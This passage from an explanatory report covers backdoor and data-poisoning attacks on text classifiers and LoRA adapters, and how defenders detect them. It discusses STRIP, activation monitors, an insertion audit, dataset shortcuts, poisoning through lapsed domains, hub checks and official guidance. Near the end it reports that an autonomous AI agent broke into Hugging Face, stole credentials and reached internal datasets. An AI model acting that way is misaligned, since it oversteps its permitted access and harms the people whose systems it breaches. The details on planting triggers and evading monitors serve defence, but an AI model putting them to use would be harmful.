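A filter can also check each text before a model acts on it. STRIP mixes the text with parts of other texts and measures how much the model's predictions vary. They should vary for an ordinary text but stay the same if the text contains a trigger. Afane and colleagues found that STRIP reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 20% when the trigger was a rare word in IMDB reviews, but it was much less effective when the trigger was the fictional platform's name.

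Lelle found that predictions varied less in clean adapters than in poisoned ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on. Clean adapters kept calling hostile prompts hostile when Lelle added harmless text. Poisoned adapters were less consistent because the trigger didn't always outweigh the rest of the prompt. STRIP's usual rule, which treats low variation as a sign of poisoning, would have ranked all three clean adapters as more suspicious than the three poisoned ones. A defender should therefore test the rule on a known clean model for the same task before relying on it.

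Other filters monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers of this kind that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some were built without knowledge of the trigger. The paper cautions that the classifiers may fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade them. They may also not work against token injection, because a positive label is a normal output and the model's internal activity may look normal too.

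The choice of method depends largely on what the defender has.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on injected tokens with correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | The model's attention weights and labelled text that contains the token | Yes, but the published examples use only two reviews |
| Lelle's phrase test | The adapter, its base model, test inputs and clean adapters for setting a threshold | No |
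| Lelle's weight statistic | The adapter's weights and clean adapters with the same base model and rank | No |
| SCOUT | The labelled training data and enough computing power to train a temporary model | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights and tokenizer of a model that writes text | No |
| STRIP | The model's output probabilities and a supply of ordinary text | Not in the tests by Lelle or Afane and colleagues |

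### An insertion audit

A more direct check is to insert suspicious items into ordinary text and count how many predictions change. This requires neither the weights nor a clean reference model, so it also works on a model that the defender can only use online. The audit has five steps.

1. Collect a few hundred texts from each class, preferably from a source other than the suspect dataset.
2. Make a list of items to test. If the training data are available, start with the tokens and kinds of token that have a suspiciously strong link to one label. Otherwise, try general kinds of item, such as dates, markup, place names and numbers.
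3. Record the model's prediction for each original text.
4. Insert one item at a time and record the new prediction. Use several examples of each kind and put them in different places.
5. Repeat the test with random, irrelevant words as a control.

For each item and label, the defender then calculates

change rate = texts whose prediction changes to the label / texts that originally had another prediction

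Suppose the model classes 400 reviews as negative. If adding random words turns four of them positive (1%) and adding a date turns 380 positive (95%), the date clearly controls the model. A date that changed 20 predictions (5%) would also deserve attention. If the date changed none, the true rate for similar reviews would probably be below 0.75%, but this result wouldn't apply to items that the defender didn't test.

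Unlike the accuracy gap, the change rate can reach 100% even if the model makes no mistakes on ordinary text. The Brown group's IMDB experiment, which put a date in every test review, is good evidence that an audit can detect token injection. But the group knew to test dates, whereas a defender has to work out what to test.

A defender may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that other words could also set off the backdoor. Injected dates behave similarly. But writing Lelle's second trigger in capitals reduced its success rate from 82% to 42% in one adapter, so a defender should test suspicious phrases both exactly as they appear in the dataset and in varied forms.

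A high change rate doesn't prove that someone tampered with the data. Inserting "excellent" may change the prediction for a lukewarm review because the word is legitimate evidence of a positive review.

Users can also run the audit to follow up on a suspicious token count. If an item is strongly linked to one label but inserting it barely changes the predictions, the model probably hasn't learned to rely on it. If the predictions do change, a user with the training data can delete the item, train again and repeat the audit. A user with only the adapter can remove that kind of item from incoming text, provided the task doesn't need it, or stop using the adapter.

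## What is known from real datasets and deployed systems

Some widely used datasets contain words that happen to predict a label, and models trained on these datasets learn to rely on those words. Deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory is much harder to document. The best-documented cases involve chatbots, spam filters and malware detectors that kept learning from new input, rather than tokens planted in a fine-tuning dataset.

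### Accidental shortcuts in sentence-pair data

The best-measured accidental link between a word and a label is in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which "nobody" almost always goes with the label "contradiction". Crowd workers were given a sentence and asked to write one that was definitely true given the first (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, used the same method.

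In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated the contradiction label. Negating something is a quick way to write a contradiction. Neutral sentences often gave a reason, and entailed ones used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged these general words, because SNLI's sample entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

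They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

Rare words can score highly by luck, so they smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each word's count for each label. A word that occurs six times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 106, 100 and 100, and its link to contradiction almost disappears. A word that occurs 2,000 times, always in contradictions, still has 91% of its smoothed count under that label. Smoothing therefore discounts rare words, much as the z-score does.

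To measure the combined effect of these patterns, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. Although the correct label depends on both sentences, the classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with 34% to 35% for always giving the most common label. Negation accounts for only part of this accuracy, since even the words most strongly associated with a label were not very frequent.

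They then tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of those may be difficult for other reasons, but the difference suggests that shortcuts contributed a lot to the model's overall score of 86.5%.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 are entailments with one of the four negation words. That is roughly 2% of the entailments if the labels are about equally common. Ordinary models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, as one would expect if the word pushed them towards "contradiction".

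How people write the examples affects the problem. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset of the same kind, contains sentences by lay writers and by experts. The three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations in the lay writers' sentences, compared with one of the top three in the experts'.

A natural shortcut can be harder to remove than an injected one. A stray date can be deleted from a film review without changing the review's meaning, but deleting "no" from a sentence can reverse what it says. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would create a new shortcut, because the word would then appear mostly under the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

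### Who could alter data that others train on

A dataset's creator can insert tokens before release, but an outsider needs a way to change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could do this to collections of images and text from the web. Many of these collections are lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. If an address changes owner, a user may receive a different image from the one the dataset's makers saw.

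In the ten datasets studied, between 0.3% and 6.5% of the images were on web domains whose registration had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the largest dataset, or over 200,000 images, and at least 0.61% of those in a small collection of faces, or about 600. The counts matter because the number of poisoned examples often predicts a backdoor's success better than their share of the data.

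People were also still downloading the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded requests without serving altered images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test how much damage poisoning could do, researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of a dataset of about 400 million, leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images, so they are weak evidence of how well an injected token would work.

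An attacker can also exploit regular snapshots of collaborative websites. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the altered text. Government guidance based on this research estimates that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

These findings apply only partly to token injection. Fine-tuning datasets for text classification are often distributed as files that contain the full text, so lapsed domains don't affect them. An outsider who edits a source text also has to predict which label the dataset's makers will give it, whereas the creator knows the labels and can add tokens directly.

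Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains in this way. In one dataset, they searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only real match belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains from a larger dataset and found nothing malicious. These results are reasonable evidence about one method in two datasets, but they don't show whether creators poison their own data.

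### What a public hub checks

People often get datasets and adapters from the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face where anyone can upload files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the company scans every file for malware each time someone saves a change, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file.

Other checks also look mainly for harmful code. Pickle files, a common format for model weights, can run code when loaded. Hugging Face advises people to load models from users they trust and to rely on signed changes, among other precautions (*Pickle Scanning*). A scanner from the security company JFrog looks for malicious behaviour in model files (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Since October 2025, the Hub has also displayed results from the file-analysis service VirusTotal. These results cover datasets as well as models, according to VirusTotal (2025).

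None of the checks named in this documentation compares words with labels. A film review with a date in it contains no code, and neither does an ordinary adapter that has learned to react to dates, so both could pass every malware scan. An "ok" badge on a dataset is therefore no evidence that its labels are free of planted correlations. A hub could count tokens under each label for any dataset with a clearly marked label column, but it would have to warn users that words nobody planted can also be much more common under one label.

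### Documented incidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes three real poisoning cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, people submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, which caused that family to be misclassified.

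All three systems kept updating on data that outsiders could supply, so the attackers could see a working model and then send it poisoned examples. But someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset has to act before the model exists and may never learn who used the data. NIST lists no case in which anyone planted label-correlated tokens in a fine-tuning dataset.

In a confirmed attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the company's processing software to run code on its servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack did not involve poisoning a model. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then stole credentials and reached some internal datasets. OpenAI later said the system was its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that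 the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

Security vendors sometimes use "poisoning" for this kind of attack too. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* page states that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and gives two examples. One is a popular model repository on Hugging Face that contained software for stealing information, which Vectra AI itself classes as a poisoned model package. The other is a laboratory study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. Neither example shows that an attacker has poisoned the training data of a model in use.

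The closest match to token injection is an unverified account on a personal blog. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026) describes uploading a fine-tuning dataset with a backdoor that, according to the post, nobody caught for six months. The blogger did not find out who downloaded the dataset or test the backdoor in a deployed model, so even if the account is accurate, it doesn't establish that the dataset affected anyone.

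The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that token injection is rare, because a poisoned classifier can score well on its user's test, and a few wrong answers in use would look like ordinary mistakes. However, the attack depends on other people's choices at several steps, and someone who only wants to get a message past a filter may find it easier to reword the message.

### What official guidance asks for

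NIST's voluntary guidelines are mainly for people who build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. They recommend cleaning training data, controlling who can change it and recording where it came from. NIST says clean-label backdoors, which leave labels unchanged, are more realistic than attacks that change labels but usually need more poisoned examples.

NIST notes that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large part of the dataset. It also warns that some methods that examine a model's internal representations failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Most of the defences it reviews were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers, so they may not work on text.

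For models that generate text or images, NIST also suggests treating the model as an untrusted part of a larger system. This approach is useful for classifiers too. For example, a company could have its spam filter move messages to a folder instead of deleting them, so that a wrong label does less harm.

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, asks users to check outside datasets before storing them, look for statistical anomalies and audit training data regularly. It also urges them to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that the data contain no known compromised material. However, a supplier could sign the certificate dishonestly, or without knowing that the data contain an accidental shortcut.

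Two of the agencies' other recommendations offer limited protection. They advise keeping training and test data separate, which is good practice but doesn't expose an injected token if both come from the same dataset. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that this did little against their fine-tuning backdoor.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, unlike the American guidance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, which it calls data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a test, so providers must decide whether to count tokens, audit the model or do both.

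### What signatures and provenance records can stop

Much of the official advice is about proving that data have not changed. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A digital signature links the hash to whoever holds a secret key. A provenance record lists where the data came from and who changed them. The NSA recommends that creators sign the original data and that anyone who revises them sign the new version.

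These tools work well against changes made after release, but only if people use them. Carlini and colleagues recommended integrity checks, and six of the datasets they studied adopted them. But three large datasets published after the first version of their paper still had no image hashes, and nearly all the unofficial download tools for two older datasets ignored the existing hashes.

| Who alters the data | Can a hash or signature reveal it? | How a provenance record can help |
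|---|---|---|
| Someone who takes over a web address in the dataset | Yes, if the creator published hashes and the user checks them | It identifies the original source |
| An intruder on the hub | Yes, unless the intruder can also replace the hash or steal the signing key | It identifies the last good version |
| A contributor, before the creator signs the dataset | No | It can show who made the change |
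| The creator, before release | No | It may lead to an unaltered copy of the texts |

A dataset's signature is valid even when the creator added the tokens, because the user receives exactly what the creator published. The signature confirms which key signed the file, not whether the contents are safe, and even a new account with no history can sign a dataset. If someone finds the tokens, the signature makes it harder for the creator to claim that an intruder added them later, and good records help users find every model trained on that version.

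A provenance record can be more useful before training, if the user checks the dataset against it. Many datasets on public hubs are cleaned or reformatted copies of older ones. If the record names the original, the user can download it from an independent source and compare the two line by line. A date that appears in thousands of reviews in the new copy but in none of the originals would be obvious. If the creator collected the texts personally, there may be no original, and the user has to rely on counting tokens and testing the trained model.
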